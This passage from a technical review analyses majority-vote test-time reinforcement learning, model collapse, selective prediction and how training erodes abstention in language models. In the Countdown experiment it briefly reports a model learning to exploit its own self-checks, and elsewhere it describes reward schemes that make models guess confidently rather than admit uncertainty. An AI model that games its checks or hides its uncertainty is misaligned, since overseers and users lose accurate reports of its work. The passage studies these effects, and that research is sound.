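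Contrary to the paper's claim, measuring reward accuracy requires reference answers, because the measure compares each majority-vote reward with the reward that the reference answer would give. A team without reference answers would need another way to detect collapse.

### Two sources of error in a majority vote

A vote can select a wrong answer because the model prefers it, or because of an unlucky sample. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these causes for questions with two possible answers and an odd number of samples, m. Let ρ be the chance that one sampled answer is right. Then define:

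- B = 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong (ρ < 1/2), and 0 if it is right.
- V = the chance that the winner of the vote differs from the model's more probable answer.
- U = the chance that the winner of the vote is wrong.

The decomposition is

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

When the model's most likely answer is right, B is 0 and U = V, so only an unlucky sample produces an error. When that answer is wrong, B is 1 and U = 1 − V, so only an unusual sample produces the right label. The paper also proves that V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²), a bound that shrinks exponentially as m grows.

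For a model that gives its preferred answer 60% of the time, the exact binomial probabilities are:

| Samples per question | Error if the 60% answer is right | Error if the 60% answer is wrong | Error in a pool with 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 46% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% | 41% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% | 36% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% | 32% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 30% |

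Drawing more samples measures the model's preference more accurately, which removes errors caused by luck but not those caused by a wrong preference. When the model prefers a wrong answer, more samples even remove the lucky votes that would have given the right label. A 60% majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so identifying the wrong majorities generally requires outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the 30% floor in the example would be higher in a harder pool.

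Wang, Wang and colleagues hold the model fixed within each update, but over repeated updates a sampling error can become a systematic one. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, an unlucky vote selects that answer, and training on it pushes its share above 50%. Taking more samples in the next round would then make the vote more likely to select the wrong answer.

### How correct answers disappear

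Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems under three conditions: with reference answers, with all majority-vote labels, and with majority-vote labels after removing the wrong ones. Performance with all the majority-vote labels rose and then fell quickly, while removing the wrong labels stabilised it. When the wrong labels were kept, label accuracy declined steadily before performance dropped sharply, as one would expect if training on wrong labels leads to more wrong labels. Removing them requires reference answers, so the method can help diagnose the collapse but can't prevent it in a pipeline without those answers.

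Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems during TTRL. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems became less accurate, while the model learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch. The damage was concentrated in the weakest model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the results were:

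| Model | Problems that got worse | Problems learned from scratch | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

Lin and colleagues overstate the case when they call the headline gains largely an illusion of learning. Llama's average accuracy rose even though its accuracy fell on more than half the problems, so the losses must have been smaller on average than the gains. Many of the gains came on problems that the model had already solved sometimes and now solved reliably. Although this is sharpening, it still helps someone who asks for a single answer.

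Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ultimately got worse at or never solved, the correct answer initially received about 58% of the votes, but almost none by the final third of training. Some decline was inevitable because Lin and colleagues chose these problems by their outcome. It is more telling that Llama rarely recovered on problems it had got worse at.

One proposed warning sign is a fall in the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. Measuring it requires no reference answers. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it fell. A falling flip rate is ambiguous by itself, because majority answers also stop changing when the model settles on the right ones.

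### How early luck decides the outcome

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park et al., 2026) calculates the chance that a model settles on each possible answer to a question. It treats training as a race between the two most probable answers. Each vote rewards the winning answer, which makes that answer more likely to win the next vote. A few early votes can therefore decide which answer the model settles on, long before it becomes nearly certain.

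In the simplest version, the updates to different answers do not affect one another. For small training steps, the chance that the initial runner-up wins is then approximately

P(runner-up wins) = 1 − Φ( d / (σ√η) )

where d is the initial gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, η is the effective step size, σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and Φ is the same normal-curve area as in Heckman's model. In one simulation with eight samples per vote and a step size of 0.02, the runner-up won 30% of the time. The formula implies that a step size of 0.005 would double the value inside the brackets and lower this chance to about 15%. Smaller steps reduce the influence of luck, but they favour the initial leader whether it is right or wrong. An answer that starts clearly behind both leaders has almost no chance.

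In a real network, the answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of the others. If the leading answer is closely tied to the weaker answers, its probability falls with theirs, and the runner-up can then become the most likely answer. Predictions that ignored this effect fit the outcomes only after the step size was inflated by a factor of 12 to 40.

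Hwang and colleagues included it and tested their predictions on three models that answered multiple-choice questions with a single token. Their predictions, fixed before training, forecast the final answers better than a logistic model fitted to the outcomes afterwards, even when up to 64 questions shared the parameters. Where training continued for 300 steps, the models did not later switch answers on any of the 1,792 questions where one answer had reached 95%. Questions that require long reasoning may behave differently, because many solutions can lead to the same final answer.

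### Why wrong votes can still improve reasoning

A model that settles on wrong answers to some questions does not always get worse at others. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. At a few early steps in training, the most common answer was right on one or two of these problems, and after 100 steps it was right on none. The model's scores on two competition tests still improved.

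In a smaller experiment, researchers trained the model on six problems, one at a time, for which the most rewarded response was usually wrong. The model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. These problems were not typical, since their answers had also been corrected when the model trained on them directly. The experiment shows that such transfer is possible, but not how common it is.

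*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how a wrong label can do so little harm. A training step adds up the updates from many questions, all of which change the same parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first batch of one run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still favoured the right answer on 82% of them.

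The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they push the model's parameters in the same direction. If 100 wrong labels each push by one unit, their combined push is about 10 units when the directions are unrelated and 100 units when they are the same. Correct labels share a direction, so their combined push outgrows that of unrelated errors as the batch gets larger.

Wilson and colleagues computed two updates from the same responses, one with majority-vote rewards and one with reference answers. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between the two updates was 1 (identical directions) within the margin of error on all five models. They also deliberately flipped 30% of the correct rewards. Random flips shorten the expected update to 40% of its length but leave its direction unchanged. When the flips instead followed a rule that targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect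 responses, the two directions no longer agreed.

This can be true even though wrong labels caused the collapse in the masking experiment, because two long training runs can agree at a single step and still end in different places. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the model trained on reference answers finished with more accurate majority answers to new problems. They measured how far errors share a direction only in the starting model and at steps 10 and 20, while the most stable runs of He and colleagues collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Small errors can build up when the same questions return many times, and a misconception that affects many questions would push the model in one direction from the start.

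The comparison also uses only questions with both right and wrong reference answers, which for one model was 164 of 256. This leaves out some of the hardest questions, those the model never solved, even though a majority vote can still reward a wrong answer to them.

### How hard questions drop out

Whether hard questions become scarcer with each round depends on where the next round's questions come from. Suppose a pool is half easy and half hard, and the filter keeps 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. Hard questions then make up 25% of the training set. If each round returns to the original pool and the filter's pass rates stay the same, that share stays at 25%. If each round instead filters only what the previous round kept, at the same pass rates, the share falls to 10% and then 3.6%. Hard questions could also become scarcer if a model writes new questions that resemble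 the ones it last trained on.

TTRL returns to the same questions, but a question has no effect on training once all its sampled answers agree, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong, the question remains in the dataset, but its own votes can no longer correct the answer.

### The dispute over model collapse

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on data generated by earlier models. Two theoretical papers appear to disagree about whether filtering prevents it. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent collapse, even without real data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that biased selection can cause collapse even when the original data stay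 in the training set.

| | Fu and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the filter | The model's own confidence | Closeness to a fixed target |
| Meaning of collapse | Growing error and declining performance | Variance shrinking to zero |
| Training data | Can be entirely synthetic | Original data plus the selected data from every round |
| Mathematical result | Limits on error with finite samples | Long-run behaviour of a normal distribution |

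Qiao and colleagues have in mind a hospital or bank that checks synthetic data against its own unrepresentative records. In each round, their model draws samples from a normal distribution, keeps a fixed share of them, the ones closest to the target, adds these to the pool and fits a new distribution to everything. They assume the process starts near enough to the target for selection to pull the distribution towards it. The mean then moves to the target and the variance goes to zero. With 200 samples per round and no selection, keeping the old data would preserve about 99% of the variance on average.

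Preferring answers near any single point shrinks the variance, even if that point is the true mean, so a similar calculation applies to a confidence filter that keeps answers near the model's own centre. In the earlier example, the numerical answers have a standard deviation of 10. If each round keeps only the answers within one standard deviation of the current mean, and each new model trains only on the latest selection, the standard deviation falls to 5.4, then 2.9, and reaches about 0.5 after five rounds. If the pool also keeps the original data and all earlier selections, the standard deviation is still 5.5 after five rounds and about 2 after 100.

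Whether this narrowing is harmful depends on the task. It removes only errors when a question has one right answer and that answer lies at the centre, but it removes part of what the model should learn when the goal is to reproduce the variety of human writing. Fu and colleagues limit error, while Qiao and colleagues track variance, so both results could hold for the same loop.

Fu and colleagues' guarantee must also require confidence scores to be related to quality, much like the condition that He and colleagues identified for majority voting. Fu and colleagues prove that error grows exponentially in recursive training without enough real data. If confidence were unrelated to quality, filtering by it would keep a random subset, which amounts to the same unfiltered training with fewer samples. In a later paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), some of the same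 researchers prove that the result of a single self-rewarding update depends critically on the initial model's quality, and that repeated rounds can reduce this dependence.

An external verifier avoids reliance on the model's confidence, but the verifier's own errors can accumulate. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this problem in linear regression, where filtering can reduce random error but add the verifier's bias. Suppose an estimate has no bias and a variance of 25, and repeated filtering removes the variance but shifts the estimate by 2. The average squared error falls from 25 to 4. If a larger sample had already reduced the variance to 1, the same filtering would raise the error from 1 to 4. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* summarises the 2025 paper as finding that early gains eventually level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

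Experiments on mathematical reasoning in *Spend Wisely* (2025) fit this pattern. With a reward model as the filter and the same amount of data in each round, performance first improved and then declined. When the amount of data increased each round, performance generally rose and did so more smoothly, although some runs still declined after very extensive training.

He and colleagues found a more durable improvement on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. The accuracy of these checks fell at around step 200 as the model learned to exploit them, then recovered and settled above 50%. Meanwhile, the share of puzzles that the model actually solved kept rising.

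## Deciding when to answer: selective prediction after filtering

In selective prediction, a model uses its confidence again after training, this time to decide which questions to answer and when to abstain. If it is overconfident, it answers questions on which it should have abstained.

### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 among the earliest studies. They define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f produces an answer and g determines whether to output it. If g(x) is 1 for an answer and 0 for an abstention, then

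coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / E[g(x)]

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

A lower confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk as well. The risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. Suppose a model gives ten answers which, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right and wrong:

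| Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) developed a way to choose the threshold for a given error limit. Their algorithm takes a trained network and a labelled sample, tries a series of thresholds, and uses the number of errors above each to compute an upper bound on the true selective risk. They applied it to a network that misclassified about 6.5% of CIFAR-10 images. With a limit of 1%, the network answered on 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

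The method uses the confidence scores only to rank cases, so they don't have to be calibrated. But its guarantee, which held with 99.9% probability in these tests, requires the labelled sample to come from the same distribution as the cases the network will be used on.

### Chow's rule

An error limit is one way to set a threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts it with Chow's approach, which puts a price on errors and minimises the expected loss. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses c, and abstaining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

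p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero when p > c / (1 + c), so the model should answer only above that threshold. With c = 4, the threshold is 0.8.

A model that is right 70% of the time but reports 90% confidence will answer and lose an average of 0.5 points per question (0.7 − 4 × 0.3). Underconfidence can also lose the same 0.5 points per question, because a model that is right 90% of the time but reports 70% confidence will abstain when it would have gained that much by answering.

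Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes this point and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This can help when a model is overconfident about only some classes, a problem that a single threshold cannot correct.

### Damage that a new threshold can repair

Some overconfidence leaves the ranking of answers intact. In the logistic example, the filter kept each sampled answer with a probability equal to the model's own probability for it, which doubled the log-odds everywhere. The model then reports 94.1% confidence in an answer that has an 80% chance of being right. If the threshold stays at 80%, the model also answers questions on which its true chance of being right is as low as 67%, and at 67% it loses an average of 0.67 points per question. Raising the threshold to 94.1% restores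 exactly the original decisions.

With only two possible answers, a change of temperature always preserves the ranking. With three or more it may not, as an example from Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, shows:

| Temperature | Probabilities for the first question | Probabilities for the second question | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
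| 3 | 41%, 29%, 29% | 43%, 41%, 16% | Second |
| 1 | 58%, 21%, 21% | 51%, 46%, 3% | First |

The first question has two weak rival answers, and the second has one strong rival. Sharpening nearly eliminates the weak rivals but has less effect on the strong one, so the order reverses. No threshold on the top probability can undo this, but restoring the original temperature would.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such reversals are rare because two questions have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument is incomplete, since the order stays reversed beyond the tie. Their experiments on CIFAR-100 are better evidence, because temperature scaling improved calibration but had little effect on how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

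### Damage to the ranking

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 60% chance on the other half. With c = 4, it should answer only the first half, for an average of 0.375 points per question across the whole set. If training leaves it with the same confidence on every question, it can only answer all of them, for an average of −0.125, or none, for 0. Recalibration would set its confidence to 77.5% on every question, which still would not show which half to answer.

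Rabanser and Papernot measure ranking against an ideal classifier that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. They attribute the shortfall to five causes: noise in the labels, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, a small evaluation sample, and practical problems such as a change in the type of question. Their inequality is more useful as a list of causes than as a way to measure each one. For example, the term for an overly simple model, as they define it, can reach its maximum on inputs whose true label is 0, even if the classifier is perfect.

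They also tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The average shortfall in accuracy across all coverage levels was 0.107 for the full test, 0.018 for the easiest quarter and 0.316 for the quarter they classed as noisiest. They sorted the questions by how much humans and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably also contains many hard questions. A confidence filter would tend to drop questions like these.

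Averaging five separately fine-tuned copies of the model improved both calibration and ranking, while temperature scaling improved only calibration. An ensemble may help less after filtering because its members can share a selection bias, as they did in Howe's simulation.

We have little direct evidence on which kind of damage self-filtering does. In the five-round experiment by Sumit and colleagues, the confidence filter raised average confidence but barely changed AUROC, which suggests that a new threshold could repair most of the filter's effect. But that result comes from a single run, and even the unfiltered loop reduced accuracy among the most confident answers.

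### Why a threshold fitted on kept cases can fail

A team may choose its threshold using only questions that passed the filter, because only those have labels. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee then covers only that kind of question. Suppose that, among the questions the model answers, the error rate is 5% for the kind the filter keeps and 35% for the kind it drops. If a fifth of the answered questions are of the second kind, the overall error rate is 11%, more than twice what the team measured.

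Recalibration has the same limitation, because the kept questions in the logistic example are equally consistent with rule A and rule B. Suppose the model's slope has doubled to 2 and the team fits a temperature on the kept questions, those with x beyond ±2.2. The fitted temperature is 2, which corrects the model on those questions. At x = 1.5, inside the dropped band, the recalibrated model has 82% confidence and answers. If the same curve holds inside the band (rule A), the model gains 0.09 points per question on average. If the labels there are swapped (rule B), it is right only 18% of the time and loses an average of 3.09 points per question.

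El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse a strategy that answers only where every candidate rule that fits the training data gives the same answer, instead of using a confidence threshold. If the label were always the more probable one under rule A or rule B, both rules would fit the kept data but disagree inside the band, so the strategy would abstain there. It never makes an error if the labels contain no noise and one of the candidate rules is correct. However, its coverage can fall to zero when there are infinitely many candidates. Checking all the candidates is also impractical for a large neural network.

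An early experiment with language models shows how a threshold can fail on unfamiliar questions. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, a small language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but 45% of the time on the other questions. With c = 4, a team that looked only at SQuAD would set the threshold at 0.6. At that confidence, the model would lose an average of 1.75 points per question on the other dataset.

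Kamath and colleagues also trained a calibrator, a separate small model that predicts whether an answer is right. Its inputs were the passage length, the answer length and the five highest answer probabilities. For one version, they added examples from an outside dataset to the training data, always using a different outside dataset from the one in the test.

| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
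|---|---|
| The model's top probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator fitted on SQuAD | 53.7% |
| Calibrator fitted on SQuAD and outside examples | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

The outside examples accounted for only 2.4 of the 7.8 points gained. Because the calibrator uses information beyond the top probability, it can also change the ranking, which a new threshold cannot do.

When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from elsewhere, the calibrator was hardly better than the model's own top probability. Within each group, then, the model's probabilities ranked answers about as well as the calibrator did, and the problem came from combining groups with different levels of overconfidence. The same could happen after self-filtering. If the model becomes equally overconfident on all questions, a new threshold is enough. If it becomes more overconfident on the kinds of questions the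 filter dropped, its wrong answers to those questions can rank above right answers to others.

### Selective labels and the credit-scoring precedent

In the selective-labels problem, an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Lenders have long faced this problem because they see repayment only for the applicants they accept. A self-filtering pipeline has a similar problem if its team checks answers only for the questions the pipeline kept. Abstention can add to the missing data once the model is in use, because users can correct the answers it gives but not the ones it withholds.

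Credit analysts try to fill the gap in their data with reject inference, which assigns presumed outcomes to rejected applicants. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, tested several versions on 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications from the German lender Kreditech. Kreditech had also granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, which let the researchers test the methods on people it would normally have rejected.

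One method was ordinary self-training with a confidence filter, starting from a model trained on accepted applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues also proposed a "shallow" version with several changes:

- It first drops the rejected applicants who are most and least similar to the accepted ones. Predictions for the least similar are unreliable, and the most similar add little information.
- A simple logistic regression assigns the labels because its probabilities tend to be better calibrated. A more powerful model then learns from the expanded data.
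- It can add more presumed defaulters than presumed repayers, since rejected applicants probably default more often.
- It keeps the score cut-offs from the first round fixed in later rounds.

The table shows AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better).

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUROC, accepted applicants | AUROC, unscored loans | Brier score, unscored loans |
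|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.730 | 0.801 | 0.209 |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.733 | 0.680 | 0.228 |
| Ordinary self-training | 0.730 | 0.806 | 0.184 |
| Shallow self-training | 0.736 | 0.807 | 0.180 |

Self-training improved the predicted probabilities more than the ranking. One plausible reason is that the added defaulters raised the model's predictions towards the default rate among the unscored loans, which was 66%, compared with 39% among accepted applicants.

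Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter did better than ignoring them all when tested only on accepted applicants, but it ranked worst of all the methods on the unscored loans. Across 28 variants of self-training, the correlation between the AUROC rankings on accepted applicants and on unscored loans was −0.0009. With so few variants, though, this estimate is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.37 in either direction. The variants may also have performed too similarly for either test to rank them reliably.

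Kozodoi and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called kickout, which does not require outcomes for rejected applicants. It compares the loans that a scoring model would approve before and after reject inference. Their formula simplifies to

kickout = share of approved bad loans that the new model drops − share of approved good loans that it drops

If the old model approved 20 bad loans and 80 good ones, and the new model drops 8 of the bad and 12 of the good, kickout is 40% − 15% = 25%. The measure assumes that rejected applicants default more often than accepted ones. Its ranking of the 28 variants correlated at 0.41 with their ranking on the unscored loans, which is better than the standard test but still weak.

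The unscored loans may not be fully representative either. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the default rate among accepted and rejected applicants combined would have been 58%, below the 66% in the unscored sample. The sample must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps because its loans came from another period.

The team behind a self-filtering pipeline can get its missing labels more cheaply than a lender can, because it doesn't have to lend anyone money to check a dropped question.

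### Does abstention follow confidence?

The analysis so far assumes that a program compares the model's confidence with a threshold. A chatbot usually decides whether to abstain as part of writing its reply, so overconfidence matters only if that decision depends on confidence.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They first measured each model's confidence when it could not abstain. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct.

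GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty or topic did. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Under Chow's rule, that threshold corresponds to treating a wrong answer as about 3.3 times as bad as a right answer is good.

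The abstentions were not very well targeted. Accuracy on the answered questions was 69.1%, only 5.4 points higher than when the model answered everything. Since the model got 63.7% of all the questions right when it answered everything, a perfect ranking would have let it answer the same number as it did with abstention, but with no errors. The prompt may have contributed, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

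To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered new questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the model's risk-coverage curve was almost flat.

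This is weaker causal evidence than it appears. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the direction they added may have encoded a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. Their estimate that shifts in confidence explain 67% of the effect has the same problem, because their measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining.

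In the last part of the experiment, the prompt gave an explicit threshold, such as "answer only if you are more than 80% confident". Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but the models did not follow them literally. According to the fitted formula for GPT-4o, the instructed threshold at which it abstains half the time is

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both thresholds and confidence in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives 46%. Conversely, with an instructed threshold of 80%, GPT-4o would need a confidence of almost 99% to answer even half the time. The weight on confidence was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek 671B and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers rephrased the prompt. A team that wants a particular error rate therefore has to test the instruction on labelled questions for each model.

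Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Correcting the token probabilities after filtering may therefore not fully correct a chatbot's decisions to abstain.

If a self-filtered model responded to confidence as GPT-4o did, a five-percentage-point rise in confidence, about the size of the drift in the five-round experiment, would lower its abstention rate by about six points. This is an extrapolation, since Kumaran and colleagues did not train any model on filtered data. They tested models from 2024 and 2025 that had to answer without reasoning first, so newer models that reason before answering may behave differently.

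## What becomes of "I don't know" and of refusals

How often a chatbot abstains depends partly on the examples of abstention in its training data, and self-training can remove them in several ways.

A confidence filter removes "I don't know" answers and refusals by dropping whole questions. Models abstain mostly when they are unsure, and the filter discards the questions they are unsure about, along with every response to them. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" 30% of the time on a hard question and otherwise makes scattered guesses. If the filter requires at least seven of eight samples to agree, the question has only about a 0.1% chance of entering the training set with "I don't know" as its answer.

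Checking answers against a reference key removes abstentions from the training data even when the question is kept. The key to a mathematics problem contains a number, so "I don't know" never matches it and scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so training favours guessing. In a majority vote, "I don't know" counts as another answer and wins only if it is more common than any single guess. That can happen when the guesses are widely scattered, but not if the model hardly ever abstains.

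Doubt can also disappear from the reasoning that comes before an answer. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that learned well from hesitant reasoning still gave words such as "wait" and "alternatively" a lower probability than other words. A filter based on token probabilities would therefore tend to reject hesitant solutions. Suppose 990 of a solution's tokens have probability 0.95 and the other 10, which express doubt, have probability 0.1. The solution's average log-probability is −0.074, compared with −0.051 for one whose tokens all have probability 0.95, so the filter would rank the hesitant solution lower even if both reach the same answer.

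### What models do with unfamiliar questions

An early explanation of why these losses matter comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They call a training example unfamiliar if it requires knowledge that the model did not acquire in its original training. Fine-tuning has trouble teaching the right answer to such a question, but the model can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of response these questions usually get. Kang and colleagues call this response an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

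P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the training target for each one and L is the loss. The guess ignores the question. In ordinary fine-tuning it equals the mix of responses among the unfamiliar examples, so if 80 of 100 have "I don't know" as their target, the blind guess is "I don't know" 80% of the time.

In one multiple-choice experiment with Llama 2 7B, Kang and colleagues set the target to B for half the unfamiliar training examples and to C for the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

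Another experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the original model and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar it was. They then trained three versions:

| Training targets | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer for every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
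| The same number of "I don't know" targets, spread at random | "I don't know" about as often as for familiar questions |

The training data had the same number of abstentions in the last two versions, so what mattered was which questions they were attached to.

The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning. When a right answer scored 2 points and both wrong answers and abstentions scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstentions scored 0 instead, it increasingly abstained. Under this second scheme, an answer with probability p of being right scores 5p − 3 on average, so abstaining is better when p is below 60%, as Chow's rule implies. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else resembles the first scheme, which led to guessing, because it treats errors and abstentions alike.

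Kang and colleagues changed the targets of unfamiliar examples, whereas a confidence filter drops the examples. Their theory still suggests that filtering would not teach a model to abstain. If some unfamiliar questions pass the filter, they come with confident answers, so the model's blind guess becomes a confident answer. If none pass, the training data don't show how to respond to such questions, and the model has to extrapolate from familiar ones, much as the logistic model did across its dropped band.

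### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of training only on problems that have answers. They trained four models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but a right answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0.

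Abstention fell in all four models. On a set of unanswerable word problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The "hallucination tax" is Shi and colleagues' name for this loss. (They speak of refusal rates, but this is abstention in the sense used here.)

In another version, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini model created these by editing ordinary problems. One edit replaced the set of numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers", which left the problem without a definite answer. The table compares the models trained without and with the unanswerable problems. The first three result columns show abstention rates on unanswerable questions.

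| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Edited competition problems | Average accuracy on five answerable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

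Three of the models learned to abstain but lost two to four points of accuracy. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data, when its average abstention rate reached about 90%. Larger shares of unanswerable problems also reduced accuracy more. With half the problems unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

Flawed training problems may account for some of the lost accuracy. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 13% of o3-mini's edits had failed. Some of the edited problems may still have had an answer, in which case the training rewarded the model for abstaining on solvable problems.

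All 1,032 factual questions used to measure abstention were unanswerable, so a model that wrote "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. The answerable questions covered only mathematics and physics, so they can't be used to check whether the models had also stopped answering ordinary factual questions.

### Abstention at each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention throughout a complete training pipeline. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Its main metric is recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should.

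For the comparison by stage they used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training:

| Stage | What it trains | Change in abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating example responses | Up for most kinds of question, but sharply down for those with missing context |
| Preference optimisation | Favouring the better of two responses | Up for most kinds of question |
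| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Producing responses that a program can check | Down |

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that recall fell for questions with missing context because the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. That would fit Kang and colleagues' account, in which a model's response to a type of question depends on the examples of that type it trained on.

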